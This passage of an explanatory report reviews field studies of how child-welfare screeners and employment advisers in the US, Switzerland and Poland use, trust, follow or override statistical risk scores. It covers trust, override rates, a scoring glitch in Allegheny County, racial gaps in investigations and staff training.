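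No study has directly compared teams with individuals either, or giving the score to a screener with giving it only to a supervisor. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more when larger teams used it. This suggests group discussion may help, but the county did not assign people to teams at random, and larger teams may have differed in other ways. Comparing Allegheny with Colorado would not settle the question, because the counties differ in their models, records and populations as well as in how they hold meetings.

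Some of these tests would take little extra work. Douglas County was already drawing lots each morning to decide which teams would see a score, and it could have used the same draw to decide which of those teams saw it first.

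## How caseworkers read a score and when they trust it

Douglas County's screening teams usually decided before they opened the score, so their meetings show how caseworkers react to a score that matches or differs from their own judgement. Eiermann and colleagues analysed 41 filmed meetings covering 207 referrals. Only some of these referrals came with a score, because the county was running its randomised trial at the time.

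When the score matched the team's decision, someone remarked that it made sense and the team moved on to the next family. Eiermann and colleagues found no caseworker who questioned a score that supported the decision.

Caseworkers found mid-range scores frustrating. One team was unsure whether a complicated referral justified an investigation, and a score of 8 didn't help. One caseworker described a 12 as "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores "useless". The caseworkers were partly misreading the scale. At the time, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, so an 8 was fairly reassuring, and even a 20 meant only a 35% chance. A chart of these percentages appeared on the same screen, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. They could have agreed to investigate above a certain percentage, so that no score was neutral, but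 Eiermann and colleagues found no team that reasoned this way.

Teams discussed scores most when they differed from the team's own judgment, but they mostly talked about what might be wrong with the score. They often guessed the score before opening it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and a colleague said 15. The caseworker asked about the family's history, heard that it was "not too bad", and stuck with 8.

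Only two decisions changed, both after a high score prompted a second look at facts the team already had. In one, the team had meant to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. A score of 16 led a caseworker to reconsider some cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, the team had meant to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

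Eiermann and colleagues also ran a logistic regression of the decision to screen in on the score. The coefficient was −0.02 per point (standard error 0.04), so each extra point went with about 2% lower odds of an investigation, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. This result only weakly confirms their conclusion that scores rarely changed decisions, because the margin of error is wide. A score ten points higher could go with 60% lower odds or 80% higher odds. Decisions in the county had also followed risk only loosely before anyone could see a score. When the tool's developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, scored old referrals from 2016 and early 2017, they found that staff had screened in 46% of the children with a score of 1 and fewer than 60% of those with a score of 20. The transcripts are better evidence than the regression because, in them, teams explain why they would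 not change their minds.

All of this evidence comes from one wealthy county, in the first months of the first version of its tool. The caseworkers knew about the cameras but not what questions the researchers would ask. Staff elsewhere have responded more to scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, in which giving supervisors a score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk.

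### Testing the caseworkers' objections

Douglas County's caseworkers said they dismissed scores because the model relied too heavily on the past, gave too much weight to particular risk factors, or missed the context. Readers can check these claims against the developers' published description of the predictors.

The caseworkers were right that the model leaves out what the caller alleges. From the current referral, it uses only the number of people named and their roles, such as victim, sibling or alleged perpetrator. One team had decided to investigate a report that a child was injured in a fight with the mother. A caseworker remarked that without the family's long record the score "would be a 1", and the model would probably give a low score to an injured child whose family has no record.

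The developers fitted the model to past removals in the Denver area, so each record has the weight that helped most in predicting them. The caseworkers' reasons for caution therefore don't show that the model overrates history. The scores also have some connection with serious harm. Children who scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as others to have a later fatal or near-fatal incident on file. For Black children the ratio was only 1.4. The numbers were too small to establish a real difference between groups, but the developers thought that screeners should know about it. The lower ratio is a good reason for caution with high scores for Black children, though the caseworkers gave other reasons.

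One team dismissed a score of 19 because the family's problems were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. The model does distinguish recent events from old ones, because it counts earlier referrals and allegations separately for the past 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and for the time before that.

The complaints about particular risk factors were mostly guesswork. Caseworkers thought that parents' drinking, sexual abuse and young children strongly affected the score. The model does use the children's ages and counts of earlier referrals by type, but drinking alleged in a new report cannot affect the score. One team blamed a high score on alcohol when the new report alleged drinking but added that the parents had been sober for two weeks. Any effect of alcohol on that score would have come from earlier referrals.

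Caseworkers also assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but the model had no data on adults' criminal records. It did include active court cases, and juvenile justice cases for both the adults and the children on a referral, so the belief had a little truth in it. The teams probably made the mistake because they could look up parents' court records themselves and had just discussed them. Because the score leaves out a parent's conviction, a team should weigh the conviction in addition to the score. A caseworker who thinks the score already includes it is likely to discount one or the other.

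The same belief would have been correct in Allegheny County, because the AFST uses criminal history, including old jail records. A worker there objected that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the GroupLens research lab's summary of its AFST study.

The complaint about context was accurate for the Douglas County model. None of its predictors reflects the caller's credibility, although caseworkers gave much more weight to a police officer than to a parent in the middle of a divorce. The model also does not distinguish a parent who lives with the child from one who does not. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. Their explanation is consistent with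 how the model works, since it counts the records of every parent on the referral.

Sometimes the context was relevant to the decision but not to the score. Caseworkers defended four decisions to screen out by saying the family already had a social worker or the parents already had a referral to a counsellor. The model includes active child welfare cases, and state rules allow a caseworker to deal with a new concern within an open assessment. The score may well have been accurate about the risk in these families, even though a second investigation would have been unnecessary.

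The caseworkers applied even their correct objections selectively. The current allegation is missing from every score, including those that teams accepted without comment. Anyone who distrusts a 19 for this reason should also distrust a 2, because a family's first referral can be a serious one. Busy people can reasonably concentrate on surprising scores, but these teams spent most of that effort finding fault with the tool and little of it looking at the family again.

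### How Allegheny's staff guessed at the model

Staff in Allegheny County were still guessing how their model worked about five years after its launch. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work. Eight of the 13 had been in their jobs for at least five years.

Years earlier, staff had learned how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall an authoritative explanation of what went into the score. The county published the model's documentation online but told its own staff little about it, because the designers feared that staff who understood the model would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

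So the staff experimented by betting on scores, discussing surprising ones, and running the same referral with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. One screener recalled a mother with no agency history whose referral became a mandatory screen-in when staff added the father. The screener attributed this to his having children with other people who had long histories with the agency.

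Kawakami and colleagues compared the staff's beliefs with the published model, which was version 2 of the AFST.

| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals raise the score | Correct |
| More contact with public services raises it | Partly correct: juvenile probation and substance abuse records raised it, but records of neurotic disorders slightly lowered it, and benefit records had been out of the model since November 2018 |
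| More people on the referral raise it | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Wrong since 2018 |

The staff may have been more accurate about family size than the model's weights suggest, because a household gets the score of its highest-scoring child.

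Improving a model cannot increase trust among staff who don't know it has changed. Years after the county added allegation type to the model at the screeners' request, some staff were still unaware of the change. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then watched a score rise after adding caregiver substance abuse and neglect to an old truancy referral.

Withholding details of the scoring from staff did not entirely prevent the behaviour the designers feared. One staff member who had worked out that the type of allegation affected the score avoided entering too many types, so as not to raise it unfairly.

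### Four things people call trust

Studies of these tools use "trust" for several attitudes, and a caseworker can hold one without the others. The caseworker may believe the score is accurate, find it useful, comply with it because the agency requires it, or feel safe disagreeing with it.

Allegheny staff had little confidence in the score's accuracy from the start, and later experience did not always increase it. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues about running the same referral several times and seeing the score go from 14 to 7, with no apparent change in the inputs. A screener compared using the tool to religious faith.

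Some of this doubt arose because the model predicts removal within two years, while staff were trying to judge whether a child was safe now. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child. Kawakami and colleagues warn that comparing how accurately staff and the model predict removals may test staff on a task they were not doing.

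A caseworker can have such doubts and still find the score useful. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said it helped when they were unsure or, in one case, in a hurry. One screener found it helpful when a caller reported a dirty house, because it was hard to tell whether the caller was worried about danger or only about a different way of living. Staff generally disregarded scores between 10 and 14, which were as unpopular as mid-range scores were in Douglas County.

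Conversely, staff may accept a score and learn nothing from it, as one early Allegheny screener had complained about families with open cases.

### Tools that Wisconsin caseworkers had to use

Caseworkers may comply with a risk assessment without trusting it. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes Bosk and Feely's comparison of two states. In one, the legislature had made a risk assessment compulsory, and staff used it strictly, in place of their own judgement. In the other, staff always completed the assessment but then mostly decided for themselves. The two states would look alike in a count of completed assessments.

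Fieldwork in Wisconsin shows what can happen to a tool when caseworkers comply with it but don't believe in it. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports on eight months at a child welfare agency that served about 900 families, where the researchers attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) covers two years and 80 meetings in the same state system. The tools were mostly scoring forms with automated results, much simpler than the AFST, so the findings apply only partly to predictive risk models.

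The state required the agency to use CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a 104-item form about a foster child. The answers determined the recommended level of foster care and how much the state paid the foster parents. Caseworkers repeated the assessment every six months, so foster parents who helped a child recover could lose money. If foster parents objected to the rate, caseworkers raised the child's scores until the rate was high enough, partly because the child might otherwise have had to move again. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees were frustrated by how little discretion the tool allowed. Caseworkers' performance reviews depended on submitting the forms on time, so the agency could expect prompt forms but had little reason to trust the answers.

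A second compulsory form covered the risk of sex trafficking. The team had to refer a child to specialists if the form showed one "high-risk" sign or three weaker ones. Staff found the list of signs useful and objected to the automatic referral. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees said that the form had alerted them to signs they had not considered, but 15 said that it missed context. One case manager's colleagues looked at the form and wondered whether a teenage client's long-term boyfriend was her pimp. A referral would have replaced the case manager, whom the girl trusted, with a new one. The specialists complained that they received many needless referrals.

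Caseworkers who already had too little time had to work around such results, an extra effort that Saxena and Guha call "repair work".

The same staff liked 7ei (Seven Essential Ingredients), a tool their agency had developed. Teams used it to discuss how trauma had affected a child and what might help. They scored seven areas and chose which to concentrate on. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees valued it as an aid to discussion, although 11 said it added to a heavy workload. The agency's leaders refused to combine the seven scores into a single number because they thought people would be more likely to manipulate a single number. Evidently staff will put up with extra work for a tool they find helpful, but 7ei did not predict anything or dictate a decision, so its popularity is weak evidence about how to make a risk score popular.

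### Whether staff feel safe to disagree

Allegheny County DHS (2024) wrote that screeners "always maintain the discretion" to treat the AFST score as one part of a wider judgement, but some of the staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed a few years earlier did not feel so free to disagree with it.

An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default for high scores. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but staff believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One supervisor described helping screeners decide whether they had to accept a high-risk default on a minor allegation, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement.

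The pressure also affected referrals that had no default. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but a researcher saw the same screener switch from screening out to screening in after a high score. The screener said, "I have to recommend it", although the score was not high enough for a mandatory screen-in.

Overriding the default also took effort, and one supervisor rarely got any sign that anyone had read the required explanation. Some staff who did get replies found them dismissive or even hostile, because they explained why the score was right. Staff said they now criticised the score less among themselves, and they thought they disagreed with it less often than before. Adherence, the degree to which decisions agree with the score, can rise in this way while confidence in the score stays low.

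Supervisors also faced pressure to screen referrals out. Investigators complained to them about visits that seemed pointless, and supervisors could not easily justify the visits because investigators do not see the score. One supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare the investigators.

In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues saw less of this. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its screen-out decision "because of the score", but teams usually kept to their decisions, and nobody seemed to see the tool as a threat to their authority.

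### Explanations and training

Many of the Allegheny staff wanted to know more about the model. One screener would have paid more attention to the score if they had better understood how the model produced it, and another wanted to see the three factors that had influenced it most. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) likewise reported that workers wanted to be able to explain the models to each other and to policymakers. Only one study in the review had asked child welfare workers about their concerns and needs.

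None of these field studies compared staff who had received an explanation of the score, or better training, with staff who had not. So there is no direct evidence that either one makes staff more likely to believe the score, find it useful, follow it or be willing to disagree with it.

The indirect evidence on training is discouraging. Douglas County's training explained that the score leaves out the allegation, and caseworkers did mention this in meetings, but mainly as a reason to set aside scores they disagreed with. The training did not prevent the mistake about criminal records. In Allegheny's early 2017 survey, nearly all the screeners said they understood what the score predicted, but only half were confident in it. Wisconsin caseworkers manipulated CANS even though they had to pass a certification in it before they could use it.

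A list of reasons beside each score would correct some factual errors. For example, a Douglas County team could have seen that a drink-driving charge was not on the list. But the list could also make it easier for teams to explain scores away, and it can mislead them. When several predictors carry almost the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and chance variation in the data can determine which one it keeps. The listed reason may therefore stand in for something else in the family's record. Explaining the model also would not help a screener who agrees with the score for fear of the monthly meeting. To help that screener, managers would have to change how they respond to overrides.

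A proper test would need to record decisions as well as opinions, because staff are unreliable judges of how a score affects them. In rehearsals before the launch, Douglas County staff said several times that they would have thought differently about a case without the score. In the recorded meetings, however, the score hardly ever changed their decisions. The Allegheny screener who denied ever changing a recommendation underestimated the score's effect.

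## How often workers override the score, and whether they are right

An override is a decision that goes against the action a score recommends or implies. The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff reject, and the adherence rate is the share they follow. These rates are popular because they are easy to calculate. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six American welfare systems including the AFST, uses the frequency of rejected recommendations to judge whether human oversight exists in practice.

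An override count can show that staff are able to reject recommendations, but not whether the recommendations they reject are wrong. For example, if two offices each receive 100 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and each office overrides 20, one could have overridden only wrong recommendations and the other only correct ones.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 30 |
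| Errors that staff correct | 15 | 5 |
| Errors that staff add | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 20 | 40 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Adherence rate | 80% | 80% |

The number of wrong decisions is the tool's errors, minus those that staff correct, plus those they add. Offices A and B overrode the same share of recommendations, but office A's staff reduced errors by a third and office B's staff increased them by a third. A manager can see this difference by calculating separate override rates for wrong and right recommendations. Office A overrode 15 of the 30 wrong ones (50%) and 5 of the 70 right ones (7%), while office B overrode 17% of the wrong ones and 21% of the right ones.

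Even this comparison treats all errors as equally serious. If office B's five corrections involved children in serious danger and its 15 new errors led to needless home visits, some people would prefer office B.

The override rate also depends on how it is counted. Allegheny County's 2019 figure for adherence to the high-risk default, about 61%, implies an override rate of about 39%. In a study of the AFST, a GroupLens team led by Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton calculated a rate of 21% for August 2016 to May 2018. They counted children instead of referrals and used scores that the county had recalculated later, so some of the children they treated as flagged never had a flag on the screen. When a score has no default attached, workers have no official recommendation to override, and researchers have to choose a cut-off themselves.

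### When the displayed score was wrong

To tell office A from office B, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. A software fault in the first version of the AFST made this partly possible. When a screener ran the tool, some database queries returned zero instead of the true value, so a father with four earlier referrals could enter the model as a man with none. The county later recalculated the scores from the correct records. Researchers could then compare the score that the screener saw with the score that the screener should have seen. (The second score is "correct" only in the sense that the model worked as designed. It can still be a poor guide to a particular child.)

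De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded referrals that the law required the county to investigate, those about families already under investigation, and those without a score. This left 11,802 referrals, covering 27,575 child records.

Screeners' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that staff had good reason to treat these families differently. Of the referrals in this range that staff screened in, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those with too low a score, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators did not see the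 score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

The fault also affected the high-risk default. Staff screened in 66% of the referrals that the software flagged, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in an extended paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reanalysed the episode with 10,946 referrals from after the launch and 12,680 from before it. Their appendix reports that the displayed score was exactly right for only 22% of referrals, too low for 53% and too high for 24%. Most of the errors were small, but of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried a high-risk flag, 1,958 (69%) did not. Only 41 referrals carried a mistaken flag. With so few cases, the 57% figure in the first paper could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction, so it is weak evidence that staff recognised mistaken flags.

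The extended paper used a regression that held constant the correct score, month, screener and type of allegation. Referrals whose displayed score was too low had 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as those whose displayed score was correct. Among investigated referrals, those with too low a displayed score had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case.

This result seems odd, because showing screeners a lower number should not make them investigate more. Fogliato and colleagues explain that the fault did not affect families at random. The affected families were probably in more trouble than even their correct scores suggested, presumably because replacing a record with a zero matters only for families that have a record. The comparison can therefore show that staff did not follow wrong scores blindly, but it can't measure how good they were at spotting them.

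### Noticing an error or ignoring the score

Staff had several ways to notice that a score was too low. They had heard the caller's account, which version 1 of the model did not use. They could open the county's linked records, which correctly showed the earlier referrals that the software had counted as zero. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the AFST existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

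The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Fogliato and colleagues point out that this could have helped or hindered screeners in catching the fault. A list of the inputs might have exposed it, since a screener would have seen "0 earlier referrals" beside a family with a long case file. But the list might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the file.

The same results could also occur if screeners ignored the score. A screener who decides from the call and the records alone will make decisions that fit the correct score better than the displayed one, without catching any errors, because the correct score is based on the same records. Some of Allegheny's screeners said they had made up their minds before running the tool.

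Screeners' decisions changed when the tool arrived, so they were not wholly indifferent to it. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff screened in 65% of the referrals that qualified for a high-risk flag before the launch and 77% afterwards, while the rate for all other referrals fell from 61% to 49%. A comparison of 2015 with the first half of 2016 showed no such shift. Yet most of the referrals that qualified for a flag never displayed it. Most still had fairly high scores, which may have been enough to influence screeners, or the launch may have made them pay more attention to family history in general.

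Staff adjusted more for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared referrals with the same displayed score and similar allegations. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but only 4 points less likely when it was too high. Scores that are too high may be harder to spot, or staff may fear missing a child in danger more than making a needless visit.

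Mistaken flags may have caused some needless investigations. In the extended glitch paper, referrals with a mistaken flag were more likely to be investigated than similar referrals without one, and less likely to lead to services, though neither difference met the paper's standard for statistical significance. This is compatible with the earlier finding that staff followed mistaken flags less often than correct ones, because a flag can make staff more likely to investigate but have less effect when the family's record looks harmless.

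According to Cheng and Chouldechova, screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019, after version 2 had replaced the original model. When staff compensate for bad scores one family at a time, they may hide a broken system, because the decisions still look sensible. An agency therefore needs automatic checks on its inputs, like Douglas County's, even if its caseworkers are good at their jobs.

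### New screeners and old ones

If experience of working without a score helps staff to resist a wrong one, an agency could lose that protection as people leave. Cheng and Chouldechova looked for signs of this in 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They sorted the county's 76 screeners into three groups:

- 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals before the AFST and 300 after it
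- 16 junior screeners, who started after the launch and had handled at least 300
- 49 temporary or occasional screeners, who handled a quarter of all referrals between them

Senior and junior screeners received referrals with nearly the same average score. Senior screeners investigated more often at every score, while junior screeners followed the score more closely. With the allegations and other known facts held constant, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in a senior screener's chance of screening in a referral, and about 1.1 percentage points in a junior screener's. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the rise totals about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior screeners.

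Temporary screeners' decisions followed the score about as loosely as senior screeners' did, which complicates the explanation that newer staff rely on the tool because they never learned to work without it. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complicated referrals to experienced staff, and such referrals may give a screener more reason to depart from the score. Cheng and Chouldechova say that they studied patterns in decisions, not the quality of decisions.

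Experience made no difference to how screeners responded to the glitch. On referrals without a high-risk flag, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points among senior screeners, 15 among juniors and 14 among temporary staff. So although junior screeners followed the score more closely on average, they were no worse at making up for its errors.

That is reassuring about 2016 to 2018, when newcomers could presumably get help from colleagues who remembered the old way. It is much weaker evidence about an office where nobody remembers it. If each new group of screeners follows the score a little more closely, wrong scores will change more decisions. If they also open the underlying records less often, they will be less likely to notice the errors. Child protection agencies lose staff quickly, so this could happen within a few years of a launch. The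 adherence rate would not reveal the problem, because it would rise, and managers might well take that as good news.

Cheng and Chouldechova recommend training that preserves what experienced staff know. Such training could have new screeners practise on old referrals with the score hidden, then compare their reasons with a senior colleague's.

### Comparing staff with a score-only rule

The other main argument for overrides in Allegheny concerns race. The GroupLens study compared the decisions staff made with the AFST's help between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of letting the tool decide alone. Under that policy, the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else.

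Under the score-only rule, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff actually investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

In April 2022, two days before the paper's conference began, the county sent the researchers an updated dataset and new instructions for preparing it. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis and reported in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that the main finding still held. GroupLens, in its own summary, gives the new figures as 68% and 50% for the score-only rule and 50% and 43% for staff. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own sample but counted referrals instead of children.

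| Comparison | Score-only rule: Black / other | Gap | Staff with the score: Black / other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, cut-off of 15 | 71% / 51% | 20 points | 62% / 53% | 9 points |
| Updated data, cut-off of 15 | 68% / 50% | 18 points | 50% / 43% | 7 points |
| Referrals, same number of investigations as staff | 66% / 51% | 15 points | 62% / 53% | 9 points |

("Other" means white children in the first two rows, and referrals with no Black child in the third.)

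The third comparison is the fairest because Fogliato and colleagues picked the highest-scoring referrals until they reached the number that staff had screened in. GroupLens used a cut-off of 15, partly because it would have produced roughly as many investigations as staff did in the original data, but in the updated data it would have led to investigations of far more children of both races. Matching the numbers shrinks the gap under the rule from 18 or 20 points to 15, which is still larger than the gap under staff decisions. GroupLens also tried every cut-off from 10 to 20, and staff decisions had the smaller gap each time, although the rule produced nearly its largest difference between the races at 15.

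Staff narrowed the racial gap by giving weight to things other than the score, such as the allegation, rather than by treating the score differently by race. In the regressions by Fogliato and colleagues, a higher score raised the chance of an investigation by about the same amount for both groups. Most of the workers GroupLens interviewed likewise described the smaller gap as a side effect of looking at the whole case. Staff also narrowed the gap between poor neighbourhoods and others. A score-only rule would have screened in 65% of referrals from poor neighbourhoods and 54% of others, while staff screened in 58% and 57%.

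No agency has used a score-only rule. Allegheny County designed the AFST to advise staff and says that it never lets the tool decide alone. GroupLens chose the comparison because critics fear that a county short of money might one day automate the decision, and the figures are a good argument against doing so. But a county deciding whether to adopt a score needs to compare staff who have one with staff who don't. Fogliato and colleagues found that before the launch, staff screened in 68% of referrals involving Black children and 59% of others, the same 9-point gap as afterwards. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that access to a score narrowed the racial gap in investigations among low-scoring children. A tool that would produce a wider racial gap than staff if it decided alone can therefore leave the gap unchanged, or narrow it, when staff use it.

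A smaller gap in investigation rates also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Equal rates would leave some children unprotected if their group really faces more danger, but would be an improvement if the records exaggerate that danger. GroupLens acknowledges this, and also reports that the AFST predicted the events it was trained on better than staff did, though staff were trying to judge something else.

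### Mornings and afternoons in a western county

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, are less favourable to discretion. Vaithianathan led the development of the AFST. The study covers a large, unnamed county in the western United States that introduced a 1-to-20 score in December 2021. Screening teams there meet for an hour in the morning or the afternoon to discuss up to four referrals each. Because of a limitation in the county's case-management system, the software could show the score only in the morning sessions.

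That sounds close to an ideal experiment, since families can't control when a team discusses their referral. The plan was to use about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, one for each child on each referral. A difference-in-differences design would compare how much morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch. If mornings had always been stricter, the comparison would cancel that out.

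The abstract reports modest effects that faded with time. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and moved some screened-in families to a less intrusive kind of assessment, but it had no clear effect on high-risk referrals. In the fullest regression, teams that used the score were about 9 percentage points less likely to screen in low-risk and medium-risk referrals, with smaller differences for the other categories.

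These estimates deserve little confidence. In their discussion of limitations, Haim and Vaithianathan say that unreliable timestamps kept them from separating mornings from afternoons throughout the period and made a difference-in-differences estimate impossible, although the abstract describes that design. Without it, we can't tell whether mornings differed from afternoons all along, and they may well have. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both groups. Teams could also choose whether to open the score. In a simple comparison, they screened in 46% of children when they used it and 39% when they did not, which is the opposite direction from the regression result.

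The paper also reports that use of the score rose over time while its apparent effect on decisions shrank. The colour of the display seemed to matter at one boundary. Investigations rose when the estimated risk crossed from "high" (orange) to "very high" (red), although families just either side of that line have almost the same estimated risk. There was no such change at most other boundaries. Staff who respond to a colour in this way are not using their discretion to correct the model.

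Haim and Vaithianathan also report that a policy based on the score would have predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. They suggest that counties consider a default like Allegheny's for high scores, arguing that advice with no force behind it soon stops affecting decisions. But they concede that the law requires screeners to assess the current allegation, which the score leaves out. A team can therefore follow the law when it closes a high-scoring referral, even if the child later enters foster care for another reason.

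### Where overrides help and where they cost

Evidence from other fields suggests that overrides can easily do more harm than good. Fogliato and colleagues review studies in which managers made results worse by overruling automated prices or stock orders. In one exception they describe, shop managers improved on a stock system because they considered the cost of handling goods in the store, which the system did not account for. Overrides in court also raise concerns about fairness. In Kentucky, judges rejected a lenient bail recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. When clerical errors distorted recommended sentences in Maryland, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but went along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

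The findings on shop managers are the best guide to overrides in child protection. A screener who overrides a low score because the caller has described a fresh injury, or because the file shows referrals that the software missed, is using information that the model lacks. The glitch studies support this kind of override, since the investigations that followed often led to services. An override is much harder to justify when the screener has no new information and just finds the score hard to believe.

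The evidence is also better for decisions to investigate despite a low score than for decisions to close a referral despite a high one. An agency soon learns what an investigator found, but after closing a referral it usually learns nothing unless somebody calls again. Most of the support for Allegheny's staff comes from investigations of low-scoring families, while the default that the county monitors every month concerns closures of high-scoring referrals. To check whether those closures were right, a county could ask an experienced team to review a random sample, with the score and original decision hidden, while there was still time to visit the family.

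## Employment offices: predictions ignored and predictions rarely questioned

Some employment offices were using statistical models to rank job-seekers in the 1990s, about two decades before Allegheny County launched the AFST. In job-seeker profiling, a statistical model or a scored questionnaire estimates an unemployed person's chance of finding work. Caseworkers, usually called advisers, see the result, and the office uses it to decide who gets advice, training or money. In a 2005 Swiss trial, advisers almost entirely ignored the predictions. Polish advisers a decade later almost never changed the ones they were given. In Austria, a regulator and the employment service spent five years in court over how much a similar model would influence the service's advisers.

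The Swiss software predicted something different from the other two. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, distinguish profiling from targeting. Let X be what the office has on record about a person, and let Yʳ be the months of work that person would get after taking programme r, where r = 0 means no programme. Profiling estimates only

E[Y⁰ | X]

which is how the person would do without help. Targeting estimates E[Yʳ | X] for every programme and recommends the one with the highest value.

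A profile is a good guide to who should get training only if the people with the worst prospects also gain the most from it. Earlier research that Behncke and colleagues cite found no strong link between people's prospects and how much they gain from training. Someone likely to stay unemployed for years may get nothing out of a computer course that may help someone with decent prospects a lot.

### Switzerland: advice that nobody had to take

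Swiss advisers could send any client on a course or a work scheme, and clients who refused had their benefits suspended. By the early 2000s, evaluations had found that these programmes had modest or even harmful effects on average. The government hoped the programmes would work better if advisers matched them to the right people, so it ran a trial in 21 employment offices from early summer to December 2005.

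The researchers randomly gave 146 advisers access to the software and left 137 without it. They had first removed advisers who said they were unwilling to take part, so the trial probably started with a fairly cooperative group.

Advisers with access could see how many months of stable work (jobs lasting at least three months) the software predicted for each client over the next year under each of six to eight options. For one example client, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with a computer course, 5.7 with further training in the client's occupation and 2.7 with a job-search course. The screen marked the statistically best options in green and the worst in red, and the software updated the figures every two weeks. Advisers got a one-hour introduction and remained free to act as they chose.

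Advisers opened the predictions at least once for only 37% of the clients in the treatment group. In Geneva they hardly opened them at all, so Behncke and colleagues left Geneva out of most of the analysis.

They then checked how often an adviser's choice over the next 90 days matched the software's top recommendation. They also calculated recommendations for advisers without access but kept them hidden. The match rate was 12% in both groups, close to the 13% to 17% expected from choosing at random among six to eight options. Counting any of the green options as a match raised the rate to 29% in both groups.

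These averages include clients whose predictions nobody opened. The effect of opening a prediction can be estimated as

(match rate with access − match rate without access) / share of clients whose predictions advisers opened

which here is (12 − 12) / 37, or zero. The full regressions also found almost no effect. Advisers in Zürich seemed slightly more likely to follow the software when they did choose a programme, but Behncke and colleagues did not trust this result, because it appeared under only some of their definitions of a match.

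Access also had no clear effect on how many clients found work. This result is weak evidence about the quality of the predictions, because a recommendation can't affect clients if nobody follows it. The trial therefore did not establish whether statistical targeting gets people into jobs, which was its purpose.

### Poland: a category that usually stood

Poland introduced compulsory profiling of unemployed people in May 2014. An adviser interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, and the software combined them with demographic data. According to GISWatch, an annual review of digital rights, each item earned between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined which of three profiles the person was given. The questions sounded open but had fixed answers. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that "What is the main obstacle for returning to the job market" had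 22 options. It also reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

The profile determined what help a person could apply for. People in profile III, whom the system treated as furthest from work, could apply for less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned this profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many people from employment programmes and left them with no right of appeal.

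Advisers could change a profile, but the usual figure, from the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, is that they did so in less than one case in a hundred. The group said this was because advisers had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the computer was objective. Its report came out in October 2015, so the figure covers at most the first year or so of a system that lasted five years.

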